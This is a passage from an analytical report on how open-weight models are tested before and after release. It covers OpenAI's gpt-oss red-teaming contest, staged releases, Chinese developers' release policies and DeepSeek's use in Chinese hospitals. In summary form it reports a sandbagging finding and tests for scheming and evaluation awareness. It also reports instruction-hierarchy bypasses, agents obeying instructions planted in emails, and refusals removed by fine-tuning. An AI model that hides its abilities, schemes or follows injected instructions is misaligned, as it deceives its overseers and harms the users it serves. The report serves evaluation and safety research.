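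Few private testing programmes could gather that many people in three weeks, so the contest supports the claim that open release speeds up testing. It was less useful for testing the model in a particular field, because reporting an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose, would have scored poorly for novelty. The test results OpenAI had already published in the model card were more relevant to a hospital. On short factual questions, without web access, gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers 91% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 78%. OpenAI also stated that it did not intend either model for diagnosis or treatment.

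Companies could start using the models without waiting for the contest's results. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) listed more than a dozen platforms and tools that supported them on launch day, including Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Ruiz and Patel, in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, announced that IBM was hosting gpt-oss-120b and suggested using it in healthcare, finance and legal work, though hosting a model isn't the same as using it on patients. They noted that the models came without content filters and that users would have to add their own safeguards.

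### What the entrants found

Several entries concerned the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority in which a model is supposed to follow instructions. If a hospital tells its chatbot never to reveal a patient's address, for example, a user should not be able to override that rule. OpenAI had disclosed at release that both gpt-oss models were generally worse at following this hierarchy than o4-mini, though it did not know why. In one test, gpt-oss-20b followed the higher-priority instruction 64% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

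One team, Charles Ye and Jasmine C., found a new way past the hierarchy and used the weights to look for the cause in the model's internal activity. They found evidence that the model was treating untrusted text as trustworthy. ndurner reports that the same weakness affected o4-mini.

This suggests that researchers can use an open model as a test bed for closed ones. They can look inside the open model to work out why it fails, then use ordinary prompts to check whether a closed model fails the same way. This approach may work especially well with gpt-oss, because OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those it used for o3. Attackers could do the same. This is also a single example, and a fellow entrant reported it.

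One of the top 20 entries, from Shuo Chen's team at MCML, exposed weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model reasoning about whether a request is safe. *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by ndurner, describes an entry that received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. The entrant also found that the model could leak material from documents it had been given to consult.

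The contest rewarded speed, and some results needed correcting. After the deadline, ndurner found that one chart in the entry used the wrong baseline and so showed a change in the wrong direction. The model's behaviour also varied widely between hosting companies, and even between runs on the same service. A deployer that reads about a flaw therefore has to test for it on its own system, and failing to reproduce it once doesn't rule it out.

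### What happened to the findings

Two days after the contest opened, Weedon (2025) asked in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* whether the contest's findings would lead to changes or "merely documentation". She welcomed the contest but wanted OpenAI to explain which risks it would fix and why. She also pointed out that companies using open models were increasingly likely to face questions about liability for any harm.

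More than a year later, there is little public evidence of changes. OpenAI still offers the original gpt-oss models on Hugging Face and does not appear to have released corrected versions. The model card on its website still has the release date on it. OpenAI may have used the findings to improve its later closed models, but it does not seem to have said so publicly.

Deployers could learn about the flaws because each team wrote a public account, and entrants had to keep their findings private only until the deadline. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the flaws the judges confirmed, or said which also affected gpt-oss-120b. A hospital's IT department would have had to read hundreds of entries of uneven quality to find the few that mattered to it.

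A deployer that found a relevant flaw could try to fix it. In the model card, OpenAI suggests that developers fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. They would then have to repeat their safety tests, as after any fine-tuning.

Closed developers have also been slow to act on outside findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that they had seldom visibly fixed the flaws that researchers reported. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make one attack less likely to succeed. The researchers had told the company about the attack 90 days before publishing their paper, but OpenAI made the change only after publication. Its customers did, however, get the change without having to install anything.

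### A guard model built from gpt-oss

On 29 October 2025, three weeks after the workshop, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model fine-tuned from gpt-oss. This is the clearest safety tool to come out of the gpt-oss release, but the contest seems to have had little to do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the model's design to Safety Reasoner, a tool the company already used internally. OpenAI had also been working on the safeguard release for months with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying technical report mentions the contest.

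Traditional guard models learn what to block from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means training them again. Gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the text it checks, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. The deployer can change the rules by editing the policy. A hospital could, for instance, write a policy to flag every reply that recommends a dose, so that a pharmacist, rather than the guard model, checks whether the dose is right.

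OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the guard models with the original gpt-oss, Safety Reasoner and the closed model gpt-5-thinking:

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
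| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the first test, a model gets credit for a text only if it applies every policy correctly. The other two use the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Fine-tuning clearly helped. On the first test, the larger guard model scored almost 14 percentage points higher than gpt-oss-120b and slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, but it still got at least one policy wrong for more than half the texts. The gains on the other tests were smaller. OpenAI warns that a guard model trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which may also be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

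The guard models did worse than the original gpt-oss models on most tests of the instruction hierarchy, a weakness that several contest entries had explored. The guard model made from gpt-oss-20b scored 51% on the test where the original had scored 64%. OpenAI considers this less important in a guard model because the public isn't meant to chat with it directly. But the result is a little worrying, because a guard model has to read messages from people who may be trying to fool it. The tests used ordinary chat, so someone would need to repeat them with the model working as a guard to find out how much the lower scores matter.

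Others quickly began building on the tool. ROOST describes a hackathon where 75 participants tried out policies, connected the model to their own systems and tried to break it. *Open Collaboration in Action* reported more than 40,000 downloads a month soon after the launch, though downloads don't show how many organisations rely on the tool. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Cisco, which sells security products, tested the gpt-oss family and concluded that no open-weight model gave enough protection in longer conversations without additional controls.

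### Did the contest need open weights?

The contest rules barred entrants from retraining the model or changing its weights. That excluded fine-tuning, which was the most common reason researchers needed model weights in the published papers CSET surveyed. Entrants could examine the model's internals, but the rules also accepted findings based only on prompts, and OpenAI could have run that part of the contest on a closed model.

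Access to the weights still helped. Ye and Jasmine C. could not have examined the model's internal activity through an ordinary chat service. When hosting companies gave inconsistent results, ndurner could run the model on hardware the entrant controlled. The judges could rerun an attack on the same weights. Because gpt-oss-20b fits on a laptop, people could take part without paying for every prompt.

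Prize money and a convenient website can attract a great deal of testing even when entrants don't have the weights. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan held a month-long contest on 22 models whose names they kept secret, so entrants could not look up the weights even if a model was open. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make the models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action, of which 62,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, roughly a third of what OpenAI offered. The 62,000 successes are not comparable to the 600 entries in OpenAI's contest, because many of the successes may have exploited the same weakness, while OpenAI's entrants had to document new ones.

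Developers of closed models can also offer bounties for flaws, or invite testers to work for longer than a contest lasts. OpenAI reports that in May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that this work was not tied to a single launch. But OpenAI chooses such testers, whereas anyone could download gpt-oss and publish an unwelcome result.

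An earlier contest on an open model focused more on how people report flaws. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, entrants tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, along with a separate guard model. According to a winner's account published by CSET, entrants could submit flaws to the judges through a simple web page called Crucible or a testing framework called Inspect, which was harder to use but could run tests automatically.

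Deployers could rerun automatic tests of this kind on their own copies of a model, and the contest entries gave OpenAI material for a large set of them. OpenAI had asked entrants for reproducible evidence and said, in a statement Weedon quotes, that "every new issue found can become a reusable test". But someone would have to remove duplicates and mistakes from the entries and check which flaws also affect gpt-oss-120b, and the contest rules did not assign that work to anyone.

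## Inkling and staged release: outside testing before the weights are public

OpenAI held its gpt-oss contest after the weights were already public, so nothing the entrants found could affect the decision to publish. A staged release allows outside testing before the full model's weights are public. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four sizes. It published larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

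During those nine months OpenAI shared the larger versions with four outside groups. Researchers at Cornell studied how credible readers found the model's writing, and a group at the University of Oregon looked for bias. A group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text automatically, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might adapt the model. OpenAI reported in November that people found GPT-2's text convincing and that extremists could fine-tune the model, but said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

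That is hard to interpret, because the delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been capable of much harm. Two Brown University researchers had trained and published their own version of the full model in August, so for the last few months OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere. The delay gave outsiders time to work, but how much time depended partly on OpenAI's rivals.

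### What Inkling's testers looked for

Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company said it gave four outside organisations access before release. Scale AI tried to make the model break the company's written rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

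Thinking Machines says the four found no ability that would add meaningfully to the danger from existing open models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company also ran its own tests, including a set that paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Such pairs help show whether a model refuses a request because it is dangerous or because it contains an alarming word.

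The company then removed the safeguards from versions of both models by fine-tuning them to comply with harmful requests, and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to other open models.

The first outside tests of Inkling came before its release, when a serious finding could still have stopped it. It is harder to judge how thorough the tests were, because Thinking Machines gave no scores in its post, did not say how long the testers had, and described no change made in response. OpenAI disclosed more about the outside review of its gpt-oss study.

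The fine-tuning also seems less demanding than OpenAI's. As Thinking Machines describes it, the company trained Inkling to stop refusing but didn't train it to get better at biology and hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The experiment is a good measure of what Inkling can do when it doesn't refuse, but probably not of the worst that someone could do with the weights.

Handshake AI's work would be useful to a hospital if patients were going to chat with the model, but none of the four areas covers misreading a drug chart. Thinking Machines wants customers to adapt Inkling to their own work, and a customer who adapts it for medicine would still have to run the medical tests.

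### Measuring a model against its rivals

Thinking Machines assumed that somebody would remove Inkling's refusals, so it could not rely on them in deciding whether to release the weights. It compared its two models with those people could already download. Neither was more capable in dangerous fields than existing open models, so publishing them would not give many more people access to such abilities. Removing the refusals had not revealed much more capability, and defenders already had to cope with attackers who had models this good. The company concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose".

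This reasoning is common. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, described a broad consensus that people should judge open release by its marginal risk, which is how much it raises or lowers risk compared with existing alternatives. That makes sense for a single release. If an attacker can download an equally capable model tomorrow, withholding Inkling protects nobody and keeps everyone else from using it.

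OpenAI's researchers recognised with gpt-oss that problems arise when every developer follows the same rule. Suppose developers publish a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology, and the best one now scores 50. The first release can score 53, the second 56 and the tenth 80. If human experts also score 80, the tenth company has published a model with expert-level knowledge while following the rule.

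Open models may already have been close to that point in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models, some of them open, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A high score does not show that a model can produce a weapon, and experts can do many things the test does not measure. But if a developer finds its model "no worse than existing open models" on such a test, the result may still be alarming, because the existing models may also score close to experts.

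The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they call OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss a "moving target" and object that the company made it without external oversight. The objection about oversight is a little harsh, since outsiders did review the experiments. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next careful company could have used those models as its baseline.

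Thinking Machines argues, reasonably, that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defenders patch their systems and learn to spot attacks. This would justify a rising baseline if someone checked that defences had improved with it, but comparing two models doesn't measure those defences.

Thinking Machines does not treat the comparison as enough. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier. The company hopes that filtering the training data will make models less dangerous, but it admits that a capable model may work out the missing facts. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document.

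### The stages before a download

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes that a developer widen access gradually, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". The stages need not come in a fixed order, and they need not end with the weights. Outsiders get some of the benefits of openness at each one:

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
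| Early access for defenders | Find and patch weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model | Any say over who gets in |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task, build defensive tools and test what retraining does to it | A copy they can keep and run on their own premises |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | Look for the causes of a failure and try out repairs | Access for researchers the developer would turn away |
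| Monitored public access | Test the model with prompts in many settings and languages | The model's internals and control over its version |
| Published weights | All of the above, without asking permission | A developer who can withdraw the model |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, is the company's example of the defenders' stage.

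Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting of these because it offers much of what people want from open weights while the developer keeps the model. Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Its users supply their own data, write their own training procedure and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. This gives them far more control than OpenAI's service allowed in 2025. The provider can still monitor use, keep some safeguards running and cut off abusers.

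The company says this control "captures most of the benefits of openness". It has an interest in saying so, because Tinker is its product, but the claim is probably true for many users. A start-up that wants a model to write in its house style may never need the weights. A hospital often wants them because hosted fine-tuning would require sending patient records outside the hospital.

Closed developers already offer versions of this stage. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists the fine-tuning services available in July 2025, when Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and Google for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the institute updated the list in November, Google had extended its service to five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI offered fine-tuning for three versions of GPT-4.1 and for o4-mini.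 Customers could adapt some quite capable closed models, though not always the newest.

Customers can damage a hosted model's safety training by fine-tuning it, as the early experiments on GPT-3.5 showed, just as they can with a downloaded model. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompts alone, so it suggests starting with vetted defenders. It cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

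The examples Thinking Machines gives in support of the white-box stage do not quite fit it. The company lists several discoveries about how shallow refusals are. Researchers found, for example, that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affected the first few words of a reply. The company says these discoveries were possible only because the researchers had open weights. But those researchers did not need a developer to vet them, and a developer choosing a dozen trusted teams might not have picked them.

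### What should permit the next stage

Thinking Machines leaves the hardest questions for a later document: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Some answers follow from the purpose of each stage.

Defenders get early access to fix flaws, so the developer should count the fixes that users have installed. Finding many flaws is a poor reason to move to the next stage if most remain unfixed. After hosted fine-tuning, the developer should know how much retraining can change the model's behaviour, including when skilled people do it. If a version without refusals crosses a fixed danger threshold, the original's good behaviour doesn't justify publishing the weights. White-box testers should have enough time to design new tests and permission to publish their findings in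 their own words. Otherwise outsiders see only the developer's summary, as happened with Inkling.

Of the stages, monitored public access has the results that are easiest to misread. The developer can see what people attempt, and a surge of attempts to write malware would be a good reason to stop. But serious attackers know the developer is watching and may wait for the weights. Several months without signs of misuse would therefore leave the same uncertainty as the lack of misuse did with GPT-2.

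None of the stages has a hospital or a carmaker test the model for its own field, but a developer could add such a stage fairly easily. While the model is still on the developer's servers, a hospital could run it on test cases that contain no real patient data and report the model's dosing errors. The developer could correct them in the version it later publishes. The hospital would then download a better model. It would still have to check its own fine-tuned copy, but some of the work would already be done.

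Every stage takes time, and Thinking Machines warns that if the stages move too slowly, what defenders learn will be out of date. Other developers allow very little time before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its weights on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Eleven days is enough to test the model with prompts, but hardly enough to design new experiments and then fix the model. Moonshot had also set the date in advance, which suggests it was not waiting for any particular result.

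### What developers usually do

Thinking Machines did more before release than most developers of open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American research institute, reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Most developers used methods that were designed for closed models and do not account for the risks specific to publishing weights. The paper proposes four evaluation standards suited to those risks, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

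SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also found published safety test results for just 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The figure may make practice look worse than it is, since a company can publish many small or specialised models that pose little danger. Some companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, but unpublished results are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to use a model.

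Even prominent models have come out this way. DeepSeek reported no safety testing when it released V3.2 in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The article argues that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that developers need to test regularly to notice when a model is. It cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

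When developers do not test a model, outsiders often do it later. SaferAI, a French non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. The capability gap may be larger in some fields. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the gap between open and closed models was wider on simulated computer networks than on narrow tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, the institute had fewer simulated networks to test on and treats that comparison as weaker evidence.

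The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested Chinese open models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of three from DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This matters to ordinary deployers because a hospital's agent, for example, may have to read emails from strangers, which could contain such instructions. The American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but anyone who doubts the results can download the same model and repeat the tests.

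R1-0528 had come out in May, so businesses could have been running it for four months by then. The open weights made the evaluation easier to check but did not make it happen sooner. FAR.AI found a similar problem in a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, and calls its safeguards brittle in *Security Stress Test*. If FAR.AI had found something like this while testing Inkling, Thinking Machines could have postponed the release. Anyone who shares a working jailbreak for V4-Pro can expect it to keep working on every downloaded copy.

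Nobody can test every modified model that follows an open release, either. People upload thousands of them to Hugging Face, and Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards within a few months. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because trying to remove the safeguards from each one takes a lot of computing power. This is another reason to run the compute-intensive tests once, on the original model, before modified copies exist.

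### Z.AI's framework

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI published the fullest set of recommendations so far from any developer of open models. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, with documentation, if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. For a yellow model, they recommend staged release, downloads for approved users only, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red model stays unpublished until the developer re-evaluates it. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the rest of society has to adapt.

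The developer chooses a zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can cope. Tse and colleagues want open models to have a lower danger threshold than closed ones, partly because attackers can divide the work. Most people do not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but if one professional team does it and uploads the result, anybody can download and use that version.

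They also recommend that auditors get full access to the weights before release and that developers simulate the ways someone might alter them, including fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models. A developer should test again after any material change to the training data, the methods, the tools a model can use or the way it is released. A model that has passed its tests as a hosted service would therefore need new tests before the company published its weights.

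Z.AI says it followed this approach with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model SaferAI tested. Vetted security partners evaluated it first in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework Z.AI co-wrote, which does not include what the partners found. Despite the staged release, the model could still be used for harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed research in which GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

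The framework is voluntary and has no numerical thresholds. It also keeps part of the problem with relative baselines. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier, and as that frontier advances, this group will include models that would have alarmed people a year earlier. They recognize this danger and ask developers to review periodically whether a series of small, acceptable increases in risk has added up to a large one.

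### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy with conditions for releasing its own models. Only five months earlier its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. Now DeepSeek may keep them to itself. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels:

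| Level | How capable the model is | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Permitted |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | An analysis of whether it crosses a safety "red line", strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
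| L3 | Level with or above the world's best | The same red-line analysis, and no release unless DeepSeek can show and record a sufficient safety margin |

The company rates each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that separate ratings matter because a model can trail the leaders in general ability and still be unusually good at one dangerous thing. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. Alibaba and Tencent had already published advanced models with reduced hacking ability.

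This is a large change for DeepSeek, which had reported no safety tests on V3.2 a year earlier. It has promised to test models under conditions closer to those an attacker would have, but it does not seem to have promised to let outsiders do the testing. An internal ethics committee oversees the policy. It will have at least seven members, who may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and the safety margin needs only internal documentation, so a hospital or a rival's safety team might never see the evidence.

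The tests without guardrails may also be weaker than they sound. According to Exame, DeepSeek will switch off the protections around its hosted service. The model can still refuse requests because of its training, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals too. To find out what the model could do in that person's hands, DeepSeek would need to do what OpenAI did to gpt-oss, or at least what Thinking Machines did to Inkling.

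Its levels also depend on other companies' models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in March that is slightly better at hacking than any open rival. It rates the model L2 and starts the tests without guardrails. In April another company publishes a stronger model without testing it. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it drops to L1 and DeepSeek can publish the weights without finishing those tests.

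## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals: fast deployment and late evaluation

When DeepSeek adopted its release policy in December 2026, hospitals in China had been using its models for almost two years. Most of these hospitals started soon after the company published R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. The hospitals announced their deployments and researchers published their tests, so the dates can be compared.

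For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues looked for announcements of DeepSeek deployments by the top 100 hospitals in a national ranking. They searched the hospitals' websites and their accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. They also searched two research databases for studies of how well DeepSeek handled clinical cases, leaving out studies that used only exam questions. By 28 June 2025 they had found 27 studies and 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

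### The four dates

The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University was the first to announce a DeepSeek deployment, on 10 February 2025. Within a month there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals. The first study came out on 28 February, and only one more appeared before April. Twenty of the 27 studies came out after May.

| | DeepSeek R1 in China's top 100 hospitals |
|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 |
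| Deployment in a hospital | 10 February 2025 |
| First outside test on clinical cases | 28 February 2025 |
| Fix available | No clear date |

Jiang and colleagues count from 15 January, which *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives as the release date of DeepSeek's app. R1 became public on 20 January, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026). The later date is the better starting point because all 26 deployments that named a version used R1. The first hospital deployed DeepSeek 21 days after R1's release.

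The deployment date is also approximate, because it is the date of an announcement, and doctors may have started using the model earlier or later. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) puts the first deployments in Shanghai in January. If that is right, some hospitals deployed the model less than two weeks after its release, or started with an earlier DeepSeek model.

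Journals take months to publish, so researchers were probably testing DeepSeek well before most of the results appeared. Jiang and colleagues, for example, submitted their own review on 17 July 2025, and the journal accepted it on 14 November. But hospitals can't act on unpublished results, and 37 deployments had gone ahead by the time two studies had been published.

There is no clear date for a fix because each hospital ran its own copy and the studies found many different faults. Five hospitals announced measures to reduce risk. All five said they had chosen their training data carefully, one traced the model's citations, and one made doctors accountable for the final decision. As far as the announcements show, none of these measures was a response to a particular published finding.

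### What the hospitals said about testing

Hospitals clearly stated that they had assessed the model beforehand in 21 of the 58 deployments (36%). They gave results in 13 (22%) and named possible risks and ways to deal with them in 5 (9%). No hospital described its test cases, method or how it calculated its scores.

Hospitals generally reported higher accuracy for DeepSeek than published studies did. They reported 90% to 100% accuracy for diagnosis and 85% to 95% for recommending treatment. In the published studies, DeepSeek's diagnoses matched the known correct answer 62% to 89% of the time, and clinicians rated its treatment recommendations 64% to 87% accurate. The hospitals may have adapted the model well, or they may have tested it on easy cases and announced only the favorable results.

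Small tests can also produce high scores by luck. A hospital that tests a model on 20 cases and gets 19 right answers can report 95% accuracy, but a model that is right only 75% of the time would do at least that well in about one in 40 such tests. The 27 published studies had a median size of 21 cases, and 22 of them used simulated cases rather than real ones.

In the other 37 deployments, the hospital may have tested the model without mentioning it, because WeChat announcements are written for publicity. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that confidentiality agreements may have kept some details private. They still believe that most hospitals deployed DeepSeek without a comprehensive assessment, because there was so little time. This is convincing for the earliest hospitals. In three weeks a hospital can run a model on a few dozen old cases, but it can't find out whether patients do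 better when their doctors use it. It is less convincing for the 21 deployments that came after the first month, because some of those hospitals had several months to prepare.

If every hospital keeps its results to itself, the 48th to deploy learns nothing from the other 47.

### What researchers tested instead

The published studies could have made up for this if they had covered the same uses. Often they did not:

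| Use | Hospital deployments (of 58) | Published studies (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting diagnoses | 35 | 8 |
| Writing clinical records | 29 | 0 |
| Coordinating appointments | 28 | 0 |
| Recommending treatment or medication | 23 | 7 |
| Hospital administration | 13 | 0 |
| Helping patients keep to their treatment | 8 | 0 |
| Educating patients | 6 | 12 |
| Training medical staff | 3 | 6 |

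Researchers most often tested how well DeepSeek explained things to patients, though few hospitals used it for that. None tested how well it wrote clinical records, which was one of its uses in half the deployments. This is probably because testing how it writes records requires access to records, while anyone can ask a chatbot about knee surgery and score the answer.

Even the studies of diagnosis were only indirectly relevant, because none of the 27 assessed a system as a hospital had deployed it. A hospital may connect the model to its own records and reference material, which can make the answers better or worse. Hospitals also run different sizes of the model. Of the leading hospitals surveyed by Lv and colleagues, six named the size they used, and five of those ran the full R1, with 671 billion parameters. Most of the ten other hospitals in the survey ran versions with 70 billion or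 32 billion parameters. These smaller versions were made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They are cheaper to run and somewhat less capable, so results for the full model may not apply to them, as with compressed copies of Llama.

In more than half of the deployments Jiang and colleagues found, the hospital did not say which version of DeepSeek it used. A doctor there who read a worrying study of one version would have had to ask the IT department whether the hospital used that version.

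### Why hospitals moved so quickly

Open weights removed several obstacles, the most important of which was probably having to send patient data outside the hospital. At least 37 of the 58 deployments ran on private systems, and the hospitals did not disclose the arrangement for the rest. Lv and colleagues found the same preference for local servers in their survey. They attribute it partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records before sending them elsewhere.

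Cost also mattered: DeepSeek charged nothing for the weights and allowed commercial use. Lv and colleagues estimate that running the 32-billion-parameter version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year (about $14,000 to $42,000), while the full R1 costs at least 2 million yuan ($280,000). A small hospital could therefore start with the cheaper version.

Hospitals were also free to adapt the model. The First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University worked with a company, Digital Health China Technologies, to combine DeepSeek with more than 60 years of the hospital's kidney research in a system for managing dialysis. The paper that describes this work lists the company among its authors' employers.

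Foreign closed models were a weak alternative to DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues write that restricted access, cost and a poor fit with Chinese medicine had held back the use of ChatGPT in China. In December 2024, the month before R1 came out, they surveyed intensive-care doctors at Chinese teaching hospitals. Of those who used generative AI, about 90% mainly used Chinese models. Hospitals could also work with Chinese technology companies. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes projects with Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The fairest comparison for DeepSeek would therefore be a closed Chinese model, but Jiang and colleagues did not track one.

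A second survey, in December 2025, suggests that many doctors cared more about quality than about local servers. The share who used generative AI had risen to 94%, from 65% in the first survey. Half of the users said they used it more mainly because Chinese models had improved, 31% chose easier access, including lower prices, and only 4% chose data security, including local deployment. But these doctors were explaining their own habits, and a hospital's IT department might have answered differently. The size of the increase is also doubtful, because the two groups of doctors may not be comparable. Only about a quarter of those in the second survey said they had used such tools before January 2025, far below the 65% in the first.

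The government was already encouraging the use of AI in medicine before R1. In 2024 health authorities published a guide to 84 medical uses of AI. By that November, 33 medical institutions in Guangzhou were running more than 100 AI services, according to OhmyNews' *중국 병원에 들어간 AI, 의사와 치료사를 대신할까*. Prestige probably also played a part, as Jiang and colleagues think social media pressured hospitals to adopt DeepSeek to avoid looking backward.

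On 14 February 2025, four days after the first deployment in the review, Caixin's *Chinese AI Developers Struggle to Win Over Health Care* (2025) reported that hospitals and regulators still doubted whether medical AI was accurate or worth the money. Less than four weeks later, there were 37 deployments. One published study is unlikely to have changed so many minds, so low cost, easy access and fashion are better explanations for the increase.

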